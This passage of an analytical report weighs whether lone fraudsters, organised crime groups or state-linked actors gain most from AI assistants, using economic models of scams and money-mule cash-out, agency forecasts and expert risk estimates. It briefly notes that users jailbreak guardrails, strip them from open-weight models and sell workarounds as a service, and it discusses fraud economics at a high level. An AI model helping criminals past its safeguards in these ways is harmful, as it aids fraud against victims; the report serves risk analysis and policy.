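# Which Criminals Gain Most from Capable AI Assistants

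## The actors, the crimes and what it means to gain from AI

Criminals use general-purpose AI systems much as other people do, to write, translate, code, look things up and make images. A fraudster can use a model to draft messages in a language they do not speak, and a gang can use one to sort through stolen files. The most relevant crimes here are scams, extortion, money laundering and document forgery, which all long predate AI.

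Police agencies and researchers have documented many cases of criminals using AI, but it is harder to tell which criminals gain most from it. In *Weaponizing Artificial Intelligence*, a study for an EU-funded programme against organised crime in Latin America, Velasco, Flores Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) argue that AI gives people without advanced technical skills abilities that only experts used to have, and that structured criminal organisations are turning the same practices into an industry. Both claims can be true, and neither settles whether amateurs or organisations gain more. Counting cases doesn't answer the question either. Maras points out in *AI crime* that countries share no standard categories for AI crime and no standard way of recording it, so nobody knows how common it is.

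### Three kinds of actor

A lone fraudster is a person who commits fraud or extortion without a standing organisation, though often using services bought from others. An organised crime group is a lasting group with divided roles that commits crime for profit. A state-linked actor is a group that works for a government, or that a government protects or directs.

Under the United Nations convention on organised crime (2000), three people can count as an "organized criminal group" if they act together over a period of time to commit a serious crime for material benefit. The group needs no formal hierarchy or stable membership, according to UNODC's *Definition in the Organized Crime Convention* (2018), a teaching text from the UN's drugs and crime office. Three friends who spend six months advertising flats they do not own could therefore qualify. In a comparison of gains, however, they belong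 much nearer to the lone fraudster than to a scam compound, a guarded site where many workers, often trafficked, run online fraud in shifts.

Even with the narrower definition, real cases can fit more than one category. The most common reason is crime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of criminal tools, access and labour to other criminals. For ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026) describes rental platforms that let almost anyone sign up and carry out attacks, with help available for stealing the data, negotiating the ransom and laundering the payment. The platform's administrators take a cut of each ransom, and one of the dominant groups of 2025 let its affiliates, the criminals who use the platform, keep 80 to 85%.

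Because of that split, part of what looks like a lone operator's gain from AI goes to an organised group. If AI helps one affiliate on those terms collect an extra $100,000, the affiliate keeps $80,000 to $85,000 and the platform gets the rest. The platform also takes a share from every other affiliate whom AI helps to collect more.

A criminal network can also be mistaken for a lone swindler. ASIS International's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime* cites a Europol estimate that Black Axe, an international criminal network, takes in billions of euros a year through many small operations. A victim of one of those operations sees a single swindler and will probably report one.

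Government involvement also makes criminals harder to classify. Europol finds that state actors use criminal networks as proxies for data theft, ransomware and other attacks. Some of the criminals do not know whom they are working for, while others work under coercion or in exchange for protection from prosecution. Often the state is just another customer. A gang counts as state-linked if a government shields it from arrest. One that unwittingly sells to a government's agents is better classed as organised crime, since it has the same income and risks as any other gang.

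Some states also steal for revenue, with North Korea the main example. Their motive resembles a gang's, but the proceeds go to a government, and the thieves don't have to fear the police at home.

Criminals also differ in how organised they are, which is easy to overlook because much of the research sorts them by skill. Skill and organisation usually rise together, but a gifted programmer can work alone, and a scam compound can use workers with no technical training. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, uses two kinds of individual, technical and non-technical, plus an organised group, and does not include states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) adopts a five-step scale of operations that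 runs from hobbyists to the most capable states.

### Four crimes and their stages

A scam, or fraud, obtains money or data by deceit. Under English law, according to Mai and colleagues, a person commits fraud by false representation if they dishonestly make a statement they know is or might be untrue or misleading, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. Two types of scam recur in the evidence on AI. In romance-baiting, the scammer builds affection or trust over weeks and then steers the victim into a false investment. In CEO fraud, the scammer poses as an executive to get an employee to send money or data.

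Extortion means demanding payment under threat. Criminals may threaten to release intimate images, real or faked, or to publish stolen files. The second kind is called data extortion, and Europol reports that ransomware groups have shifted towards it, partly because companies now cope better with losing their data than with having it published.

Money laundering hides the criminal origin of money so that its owner can spend it. Document forgery makes or alters papers such as passports, payslips or bank statements so that they pass as genuine. Forgers often aim to beat the identity checks that banks, exchanges and employers require, also called "know your customer" (KYC) checks.

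Each crime has several stages, and AI may help a great deal at one and hardly at all at the next. Mai and colleagues use six for fraud: planning, gathering intelligence, falsification, engagement, evasion and scaling up. Their list suits a study of what information people can get from a model, but it leaves out how the fraudster gets the money. Under the English definition, the offence is complete once the fraudster has made the false statement with the required intent, even if nobody pays, but the fraudster gains nothing until the funds are safe to spend. It therefore makes sense to replace scaling up with cash-out, and to treat scale as something that can grow at every stage.

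| Stage | Scam | Extortion | Money laundering | Document forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Choose a story and set up accounts | Obtain files or images to threaten with | Acquire accounts and wallets | Gather personal details |
| Finding targets | Pick people or firms likely to pay | Pick victims who fear exposure | Find account holders and exchanges to use | Find buyers, or institutions to deceive |
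| Impersonation | Pose as a lover, an executive or a bank | Pose as a trusted colleague, or fake an image of the victim | Pass as an ordinary customer | Make the false document |
| Contact | Win trust and ask for money | Deliver the threat and negotiate | Pay the money in and answer questions | Present the document |
| Avoiding detection | Stay clear of platform and bank controls | Hide who is making the demand | Break the trail between accounts | Survive inspection |
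| Cash-out | Move the payment out of reach | Turn the ransom into usable money | Spend or invest the proceeds | Sell the document, or exploit what it opens |

These crimes overlap. The others rely on laundering for their cash-out stage, often with the help of money mules, people who receive stolen money in their accounts and pass it on. Many scams also rely on forgery for their impersonation stage. A tool that improves forged documents may therefore bring the forger a modest fee and the forger's customers much more. The stages also limit one another, so a fraudster who writes better messages but cannot move more money may earn little extra.

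### The AI tools

An AI assistant is a general model that writes, translates, codes and plans. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such a system an agent when it can also use tools and pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. An agent could save a criminal more work. An assistant drafts a message for a person to send, while an agent could also look up the recipient, send the message and deal with the reply.

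Deepfake tools have a narrower use, which is to produce or alter video, images or voices so that the result passes for a real person. Bengio and colleagues note that many tools for making fake content cost little or nothing and require no technical expertise. A lone fraudster can therefore afford them.

Guardrails are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. Users can sometimes get around them through prompts, which is called jailbreaking. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files, run them privately and alter them. Users can therefore remove the guardrails, and the developer can't monitor their conversations or cut off their access. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and some skill to run, which favours groups, but smaller ones work on an ordinary computer.

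In late 2026, public models are improving rapidly at the skills that AI research needs, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluator METR. They remain weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Fraud research has often tested older and weaker models. The newest models in the study by Mai and colleagues date from 2025, when the best models could complete software tasks of up to about 2.5 hours half the time, according to Bengio and colleagues.

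### Three ways to gain most

Uplift is what an actor can do with AI beyond what they could do with other tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring it as performance with AI divided by performance without AI. A ratio of 1 means that AI added nothing, and a ratio of 5 means a fivefold improvement. The people working without AI must still have search engines and ordinary software, because otherwise the measured uplift would include help that a web search would have supplied.

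For crime, the comparison should also include rented services. A novice who could already rent a ready-made scam site gains less from a model that builds one than the finished site would suggest. If a fraudster's income rises after he starts using AI, only the part of the increase he would not have earned without it counts as uplift.

Suppose that problem solved. These figures are invented:

| | Yearly takings without AI | Yearly takings with AI | Relative gain | Absolute gain |
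|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone fraudster | $10,000 | $40,000 | 4 times | $30,000 |
| Organised crime group | $50 million | $60 million | 1.2 times | $10 million |

Relative gain is uplift measured against the actor's own starting point, and the lone fraudster's is much larger than the group's. Absolute gain is the extra money taken or extra victims harmed, and the group's is more than 300 times the fraudster's. Depending on the measure, the table therefore supports both "AI helps amateurs most" and "AI helps organised crime most".

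For someone who could not commit the crime at all without AI, the ratio's denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning of a new capability. That is sensible for biological weapons, where one new actor could cause a catastrophe. In fraud, the ratio may be infinite even when the harm is small, as with a newcomer who steals $500.

The group gains more in absolute terms than one lone fraudster, but enough lone fraudsters can together gain more than the group. If each improved as in the table, it would take 334 of them to exceed the group's extra $10 million. Whether lone fraudsters gain more in total than organised groups therefore depends on how many of each there are, how many use AI well, and how many new people AI brings in. An experiment on individual users cannot measure these numbers.

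Murray and colleagues build the headcount into their models of cyberattacks. They estimate yearly harm from the number of actors, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. They then separate volume uplift (more attempts), efficacy uplift (a better success rate) and target uplift (larger, richer or better-defended victims). The invented cases fit this scheme:

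- The lone fraudster makes 200 attempts a year, succeeds in 1% of them and takes $5,000 each time, which comes to $10,000. If AI doubles both the attempts and the success rate, he takes $40,000.
- The group makes a million attempts, succeeds in 0.5% and takes $10,000 each time, or $50 million. If AI only helps it find victims with more to lose, at $12,000 each, it reaches $60 million.

Murray and colleagues examined nine cyberattack scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and found no consistent tendency for AI to help either low-level or high-level attackers more. They advise against relying on their exact numbers, and the result covers only cyberattacks, but it is a reason to distrust any general rule about who benefits.

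The amount a criminal gains does not always match the harm to others. Suppose the group's extra $10 million comes from 20 large companies that lose $500,000 each, while each lone fraudster's extra $30,000 comes from six pensioners who lose $5,000 each. The companies may recover within the year. The 334 lone fraudsters would take roughly the same total, but they would leave about 2,000 pensioners without part of their savings. Extortion can do far more harm than the loss of the payment, as when an attack stops a hospital from treating patients. Money that reaches a hostile government may pay for weapons.

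A criminal's gain can also exceed the added harm. If a group uses AI to replace paid scriptwriters, its profit rises but its victims lose no more than before. If it uses AI to reach victims whom a rival would otherwise have robbed, it takes more money, but total losses may not change.

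## What the economics of crime predicts

Economists have analysed crime as a choice since the 1960s. Their models predate today's AI and cannot measure its effects, but they make it possible to work out which burdens of committing a crime AI reduces and which criminals bore most of them. The models also highlight what criminals need that an AI assistant can't supply.

### Gain, risk and the honest alternative

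Becker (1968), in the essay *Crime and Punishment*, proposed that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than they could get by using their time and resources in another way. Utility is economists' term for how much a person values an outcome. With F for the punishment, the expected utility of an offence is:

EU = p·U(Y − F) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

Y is the income from the offence, including any non-financial satisfaction, p is the probability of conviction, F is the punishment expressed in money, and U converts income into utility. Someone who neither seeks nor avoids risk considers only the expected income, Y − p·F.

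AI can raise Y, the income from a crime, and shorten the time needed to earn it. Suppose a fraud takes 40 hours, brings in $1,000 and carries a 1% chance of a punishment that the fraudster would pay $20,000 to avoid. After subtracting $200 for the expected punishment, the fraud is worth $800, or $20 an hour. If an AI assistant cuts the work to 10 hours, the same fraud is worth $80 an hour. Someone who can earn $30 an hour honestly would then have a financial reason to commit it that they lacked before.

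AI can also change how much people earn from legal work. Becker expected a rise in lawful income to reduce crime, so AI that raises pay by making people more productive in ordinary jobs would keep some of them out of fraud, while AI that puts people out of work would lead some into it.

AI assistants could also either raise or lower p, the probability of conviction. Better disguises make a fraudster harder to identify, but a fraudster who uses a company's model may leave records with that company. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, including robbery and burglary, in which the probability of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the punishment did. If online fraudsters respond in the same way, a tool that halves their chance of conviction would increase fraud more than a law that halves their sentences.

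The risk of conviction also grows with volume. The fraudster in the example goes from one fraud a week to four when working full time. If each fraud carries a 1% chance of conviction, the chance of at least one conviction over 50 weeks rises from about 40% to 87%. A gang's managers can leave the riskiest jobs to others. A state-linked actor whose government shields it faces little risk of punishment at home however many offences it commits, so under Becker's model it can use AI to expand with the least added risk.

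### The cost of a wasted conversation

How much this advantage matters depends on how often the police catch online criminals. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats the risk of arrest as negligible and costs as the main limit on internet crime. Herley starts from the puzzle of why emails that promise a share of a hidden fortune so often mention Nigeria, which many people associate with fraud. In one online catalogue, 51% of the scam emails named Nigeria as the source of the money, and a further 34% named another West African country.

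Herley argues that the scammer wants most people to ignore the email. Sending it costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long exchange by email and sometimes by phone. A believable story would attract many people who later grow suspicious and never pay, so the scammer tells an absurd one that puts them off at once and leaves the most gullible.

In slightly simplified notation, Herley's model is:

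Profit = N × [d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C]

- N is the number of people contacted.
- d is the share of them whom the scammer could defraud.
- t is the share of those people whom the scammer catches.
- f is the share of everyone else who reply and waste the scammer's effort.
- G is the gain per victim.
- C is the cost of each wasted conversation.

For example, a scammer might email a million people, of whom 1 in 10,000 could be defrauded (d = 0.0001). The scammer defrauds half of those 100 people (t = 0.5) and gains $2,000 from each, or $100,000 in all. Another 1% of recipients reply but never pay (f = 0.01), resulting in about 10,000 wasted conversations. If each of these costs $20 in labour, the scam loses about $100,000. If an AI assistant reduces the cost to $1, the scam earns about $90,000. The scam breaks even at about $10 per wasted conversation.

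But the $190,000 improvement overstates the uplift, because a sensible scammer facing a $20 cost would have sent a different email. The next table adds two alternatives, again with invented response rates.

| Opening email | Victims | Wasted conversations | Profit at $20 each | Profit at $1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd (t = 0.3, f = 0.001) | 30 | 1,000 | $40,000 | $59,000 |
| Middling (t = 0.5, f = 0.01) | 50 | 10,000 | −$100,000 | $90,000 |
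| Plausible (t = 0.8, f = 0.05) | 80 | 50,000 | −$840,000 | $110,000 |

Without AI, the best choice is the absurd email, which earns $40,000. With AI, the best choice is the plausible email, which earns $110,000, so the uplift is $70,000. The number of victims rises from 30 to 80, and the extra 50 are people the absurd story would have put off.

The uplift also depends on how much conversations cost before AI. A scam compound that forces people to work may already pay much less than $20 for each one. If a wasted conversation costs it $5, its best choice without AI is still the absurd email. For every million people contacted, that email earns $55,000, and AI adds another $55,000. This is less than the $70,000 AI adds for the scammer whose labour costs more, but a compound can contact many more people.

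All of this assumes that the scammer can collect whatever the victims send. Herley counts a target as a failure if the attacker cannot get the money out. Suppose a scammer using the middling email can cash out only $30,000. Fifteen victims are then enough, so the scammer contacts only 300,000 people and, at $1 per wasted conversation, earns about $27,000. The absurd email would earn slightly more, $29,500. Without AI, the same scammer could have earned $20,000 with the absurd email. AI therefore adds $9,500 for this scammer and $70,000 for one with no cash-out limit, so the scammers who gain most are those who can move the most money.

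In Herley's model, a lower cost per attempt also helps small operators. A scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 tries has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At $1 an attempt, the same $10,000 pays for 10,000 tries, and the chance of finding nobody falls below 1 in 20,000. A gang with reserves could already survive a run of failures, so lone fraudsters benefit most from the lower cost.

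Larger operations are better placed to learn whom to target. Herley points out that an attacker learns to recognise likely victims from past victims, who are rare, and might need hundreds of examples to do so reliably. Rivals have no reason to share their examples. A scam compound can pool what all its workers learn, whereas a lone fraudster has only his own record and whatever he can get from a general model. This advantage matters more as the public grows warier. In one of Herley's calculations, a tenfold fall in the share of people open to a scam cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold, because potential victims become too expensive to find.

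Herley tested the idea against the wording of scam emails, without access to scammers' accounts. The model also leaves out competition between scammers, so it is better at showing which costs matter than at predicting what they will earn.

### Why moving the money is the scarce part

The cash-out limit in the example was arbitrary, but Florêncio and Herley (2011) give reasons to expect a real one in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* They studied thefts from American consumers' bank accounts, where federal rules limit the customer's liability for fraud to $50 and many banks refund the whole loss.

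They argue that a stolen password does not by itself give a thief money he can keep, because banks must be able to reverse transfers that need only a password. If such transfers were irreversible and untraceable, customers could send their own money to a secret account, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks could not afford to offer refunds on those terms.

Thieves get around this with money mules. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who thinks the job is real. The mule keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100 by a method the bank cannot reverse. When the victim reports the theft, the bank takes the $9,000 back from the mule and returns it to the victim. The thief still has the $8,100, and the mule has lost that amount. If the mule can't pay, a bank bears the loss.

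Each theft therefore needs a mule, and Florêncio and Herley argue that mules are much scarcer than passwords. While researchers watched, one network of infected computers collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. Most mules handle a single transfer, so using all those passwords would take roughly as many mules. Prices on criminal markets fit this argument. Sellers offered stolen bank logins for at most about 5% of the money in the accounts, which makes little sense if they could have emptied the accounts themselves. Florêncio and Herley conclude that whoever gets the money out receives about 95% of the value.

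They also caution that those prices came from advertisements, and that they knew of no published account of an observed sale. Their conclusions cover only American consumer accounts, although they note that banks also recovered much of the money stolen from several small businesses, including $1.8 million of the $2 million taken from one firm.

In a scam, the victim usually authorises the payment herself, as the mule does in a password theft, so the scammer has less need of a mule to keep the payment from being reversed. He still needs an account to receive the money, preferably one that does not lead back to him. If each mule can pass on $8,100 before the bank freezes the account, the scammer who could cash out $30,000 had access to about four mules, and the one who took $160,000 from 80 victims with the plausible email needed about twenty.

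AI may make money mules easier to find, because recruiting them is a kind of scam. Recruiters invent a plausible job and persuade someone to take it, and an AI assistant could write the advertisements and answer the applicants. But each recruit still needs a working bank account, which soon becomes useless. Criminals therefore have to keep recruiting, which suits an organised group better than a person working alone. A lone fraudster can rent a laundering service instead, but the supplier then takes part of any extra money the fraudster makes with AI.

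Competition also favours whoever controls the scarce input. Becker observes in the same essay that if theft is a competitive business, what thieves take will be worth roughly as much as their time, their equipment and the risks they run. Florêncio and Herley describe this process for stolen passwords. Newcomers keep arriving as long as the crime is profitable, so each thief's share falls, while banks and software companies respond with better defences.

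If every fraudster can use the same AI assistant, much of the advantage it gives them may disappear. Victims could lose more in total even if the average fraudster ends up no richer. The more durable profits would go to people with something newcomers can't easily copy, such as a supply of usable accounts.

### How a new crime grows

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) compares cybercrime to starting a business and uses case studies to explain why some schemes grow and others stall. Its framework has six stages. The last column of the table below applies the framework to AI.

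| Stage | What it covers | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | The technology and circumstances that make a crime possible | Anyone can use a capable model |
| Barriers to entry | The skills and resources that a newcomer needs | Writing, translation and coding take less skill |
| Pathways to scale | Ways to grow beyond the first attempts | One person can run more conversations |
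| Bottlenecks | Whatever slows that growth | Paperwork shrinks, but moving money stays hard |
| Defenders | Why banks, platforms and police fail to stop the crime | Both sides can use AI |
| Saturation | The final limits, such as competition for victims | More entrants reach the limits sooner |

Lone newcomers have the most to gain from lower barriers to entry, but those barriers were falling before AI arrived. *Plug and Prey?*, which traced sales on eight anonymous online markets over six years, describes how specialised suppliers let aspiring criminals buy abilities they lacked.

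An established group has already passed the barriers, so it gains more from whatever eases its bottlenecks. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) applies the six stages to generative AI and describes many cybercrime businesses as struggling to automate dull work such as administration, customer management and cashing out. An AI agent could take over much of the administration, but cashing out also requires accounts that other people or institutions control.

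Hughes and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the mild one, which they call vibercrime, chatbots make coding easier for newcomers but leave the criminal economy mostly unchanged. In the disruptive one, the "Stand-Alone Complex", an individual can buy or assemble an automated package that does the work of a gang. The underground forums they studied were closer to the mild outcome, and low-skilled users there got little benefit from AI coding tools.

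If the disruptive outcome occurred, lone operators would need fewer accomplices, which could matter as much as the saving in wages. Lusthaus (2025), in *The Cybercrime Industry*, finds it puzzling that cybercriminals have built a specialised industry despite intense distrust of one another. An accomplice can steal the proceeds or talk to the police. A fraudster who uses a model to translate and code needs to trust fewer people, though he must still trust whoever moves his money. An established group with reliable partners gains less from doing without them.

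### Does AI level skill or multiply it?

Who gains most from AI depends partly on whether it helps weaker or stronger performers more, and studies of lawful work have found mixed results. The gap between them narrows if weaker performers improve most and widens if people who were already good do.

The best-known evidence for levelling comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and did better work, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. In an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) estimated the gain for novices and low-skilled workers at 34% and suggested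 that the assistant spread the best workers' methods to everyone else.

Customer support resembles fraud in some respects, because it consists of written conversations with strangers. *Generative AI at Work* also found that the assistant improved workers' English, especially outside the United States, and cross-border scammers need that skill. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in which the Chinese company Alibaba gave randomly chosen support workers an AI assistant. Those workers finished chats sooner and received higher ratings from customers. Shorter chats are equivalent to a lower C in Herley's model, although a scam victim, unlike a customer who wants the conversation to succeed, may be looking for reasons to leave.

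Otis and colleagues gave some small-business owners in Kenya an AI business adviser in a randomised trial and found the opposite pattern. Businesses that had been doing well improved with the adviser, while those that had been struggling did worse.

The difference in tasks may explain the different results. A support worker deals with similar problems all day and soon learns whether an answer worked. A business owner has to decide which problem to tackle and which advice to follow, and a bad choice can cost money. Fraud involves both kinds of work. Answering a victim's messages is close to customer support, while choosing a scheme, finding partners and arranging the cash-out are closer to running a business. AI could therefore narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled fraudsters in conversations with victims but widen it in the other tasks.

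| | If AI levels skill | If AI multiplies skill |
|---|---|---|
| Lone fraudster | Novices gain most, and skilled loners lose their edge | A skilled few gain, while novices gain little or follow bad plans |
| Organised crime group | Untrained workers perform better, and the group needs fewer specialists | Specialists get more done, and the group pulls ahead of weaker rivals |
| State-linked actor | Expert teams gain little, but staff working in a foreign language gain more | Expert teams can attack richer or better-defended targets |

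Levelling would not necessarily favour small operators. The support workers in the American study had an employer, and employers can keep much of the benefit when their weakest workers improve. If AI raised the output of a 1,000-worker scam compound by 15%, that would be like adding 150 workers without having to house or guard them. The extra money would go to the people running the compound, even if every worker were a novice.

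Total fraud losses could rise whether AI narrows or widens the gap between skilled and unskilled criminals. A clearer test would be to give people of different skill levels the same task, with and without AI, and see how the gap between them changes. The task should include planning and decisions as well as writing, because AI would probably narrow the gap on writing alone. If AI narrows the gap among criminals, there should be more first-time offenders, and criminal translators and scriptwriters should earn less. If it widens the gap, criminals who were already successful should take a larger share of the proceeds.

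The commission that mules and launderers charge would be better evidence of whether the fraudsters themselves keep the extra money, which neither pattern would show. If the commission rises well above the 10% in Florêncio and Herley's example while AI makes scams cheaper to run, then cash-out is still the main limit on fraud, and part of the gain is going to the people who control the accounts. If it falls while the sums stolen grow, then moving money has become easier too, and lone fraudsters have lost one of their main disadvantages.

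## What security agencies and expert panels forecast

Economic models suggest that AI helps newcomers enter crime and helps established groups save labour, but they don't show how large either gain is. Security agencies and expert panels have tried to judge the size of these gains directly. Agencies can draw on police files and classified intelligence that outside researchers never see, and panels can offer estimates for steps of a crime that nobody has measured. Both have concentrated on cyberattacks, so their forecasts cover ransomware and stolen passwords more fully than romance-baiting, money laundering or forged documents.

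### Novices, gangs and states in the NCSC's ratings

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in January 2024, gives the clearest ranking of actors. It rates how much AI would add to the abilities of three tiers of attacker over the following two years, on a scale from "minimal" through "moderate uplift" and "uplift" to "significant uplift".

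| Activity | Most capable states | Organised crime groups, other capable states, and companies selling to states | Novice criminals, less-skilled hackers for hire and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and other attack tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
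| Moving through a network after breaking in | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC gave novices the highest rating for research and for deception. It reasoned that AI removes the language mistakes that often give away a fraudulent email, which most helps senders who used to make them. It also ranked novices above organised crime for attack tools, although it wrote elsewhere that any uplift in developing malware would probably go only to attackers who were already capable. Crime-as-a-service may explain the difference, because the NCSC considered it almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. Those groups would then profit from supplying novices with better tools.

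These ratings measure relative gain. The NCSC used the words "from a low base" only in the novices' column, and it did not estimate how many attackers each tier contains or how much they take. A gang with a lower rating could therefore gain many more victims than a novice with a higher one.

The NCSC expected highly capable states to benefit most from AI in the most advanced attacks, because they have the expertise, the money and possibly enough stored malware to train a specialised model. Its ratings are less useful for comparing organised crime with state-linked actors in general, because it rated gangs together with all but the most capable states.

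### How the forecasts have held up

In May 2025 the NCSC published an update, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It has no table of ratings, but it ranks actors in much the same order as before. The NCSC expected that in the near term only highly capable states would use AI's full potential in advanced attacks, while most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open models. Skilled criminals would find ways around guardrails and sell the results as a service, and novices would gain by buying that service.

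The NCSC expected the most important development to be AI that helps attackers find software flaws and write code to exploit them. This forecast has proved partly right. In November 2026 the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). He cited large technology companies that were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, who had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws, so the evidence so far that AI finds flaws is stronger than the evidence that criminals profit from them.

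The 2025 update also rated fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks as "unlikely" by 2027, which on the British government's scale means a probability of roughly 25 to 35%. Skilled people would still have to take part. AI has since improved faster than expected. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models beat both trends, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over two years, task length would grow 8-fold at the earlier rate and about 34-fold at the later one.

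AI agents did much of the work in several intrusions in 2025 and 2026, which the section on extortion describes. The NCSC's forecast could still prove correct, because an attack is not fully automated if a single skilled person chooses the target and approves the main steps. But that person might be doing work that once took a team, and the saving in labour matters more to the question of who gains than whether anyone remains involved. The agency's tone has also changed. In December 2026 it published a blog post entitled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

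The 2024 rating of no uplift for novices moving through a network also looks dated. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarises what the AI company found about misuse of its models, including signs that attackers once considered unsophisticated were working at the technical level of much more capable ones. But Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models, and the best attackers may avoid them. Its findings are therefore stronger evidence that novices have improved than that novices have improved more than states.

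RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a newer NCSC forecast that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across essential services. If states are behind three-quarters of attacks on UK infrastructure, they stand to gain most from this use of AI, though not necessarily in money.

### Europol on organised crime

Europol's *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) draws on thousands of police investigations. It concluded that generative AI had drastically lowered the barriers to digital crime, partly because criminals could write in many languages and clone voices without technical skill, and that AI lets criminal networks reach more victims with fewer resources. It also raised the possibility of criminal networks run entirely by AI, but gave no date or probability.

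Europol expects both newcomers and established networks to gain, but it cannot easily compare their gains because its investigations concern serious and organised crime and seldom include a lone fraudster who takes a few thousand euros. It also identifies one way gangs could catch up with states. Criminals who work for a government may get access to advanced tools and later use them for their own purposes.

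Europol was more specific a year later. *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), its internet crime assessment, reports that fraud networks now use voice chatbots to screen large numbers of potential victims before a human operator takes over. In Herley's model, this lowers the cost of talking to people who will never pay. A large call centre gains a great deal because its staff can spend their time on the most likely victims. A lone fraudster can use the same kind of bot but can follow up only a few of the people it finds.

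Europol is less clear about AI agents. It describes them in its chapter on fraud as a driver of crime that is still developing, but writes in its outlook that cybercriminals have already begun to use agents capable of running entire criminal operations with little or no human involvement. Both statements could be true if criminals are only experimenting, but Europol describes no case showing how far they have got.

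It forecasts that agents will replace much of the labour in online fraud. Scam compounds would then spend less on workers but lose some of their advantage over smaller rivals that could not recruit or coerce as many people.

### Putting numbers on a ransomware attack

Murray and colleagues tried to quantify such judgements. For each of their nine cyberattack scenarios, they first estimated yearly losses if AI gave attackers no real help. They then asked how each part of the estimate would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. Finally, they ran simulations that drew values from the estimators' ranges to show how uncertain the total was.

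Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, in which a gang of about ten people with around $1 million in resources rents ransomware and attacks a firm with 75 to 250 employees. The gang copies the firm's files, locks the originals and demands about $100,000. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, discussed the results with the others and then made all the estimates again.

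The gang must succeed at every stage. The next table gives the baseline chance of success at each of the six stages the experts considered, and the last column shows the most a perfect AI could add.

| Stage | Chance of success without AI | Largest possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Break in | 60% | 1.7 times |
| Run the malicious software | 50% | 2 times |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% | 1.4 times |
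| Spread through the network | 65% | 1.5 times |
| Lock the files | 80% | 1.25 times |
| Get the victim to pay | About 30% | 3.3 times |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 3.3% chance that an attack ends in payment. If AI made the five technical stages certain to succeed but left victims no more willing to pay, that chance would rise to 30%, about nine times the baseline. If AI raised only the chance of breaking in, to 90%, the chance of payment would rise to 4.9%.

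The number of gangs and the number of attacks each one attempts have no such ceiling, and the experts disagreed much more about quantities like these than about the probabilities. They also disagreed more when the imagined AI was more capable. The hardest part of the forecast was therefore estimating how many criminals would use AI and how often. Those numbers also determine whether lone fraudsters or organised groups gain more in total.

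Expert panels take weeks or months, so Murray and colleagues used a language model for the other eight scenarios. They instructed it to answer as five specialists, including a network defender and a malware analyst, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The model also estimated the ransomware scenario, which human experts had assessed. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In places, its estimate of the total increase in risk was less than a tenth of theirs.

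This weakens the finding that AI does not consistently favour low-level or high-level attackers, because no human panel compared amateurs with states. With the AI of late 2025, the model estimated the largest uplift for amateur phishing. It also predicted that AI would make espionage by the most capable states less damaging. Murray and colleagues attribute that odd result partly to friction from using the tools and partly to the model's tendency to give ranges that were too narrow. The estimates for amateurs are easier to believe, but they are also limited because neither of the two sets of hacking tasks tests the ability to deceive people.

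### Skill, money or the right contacts

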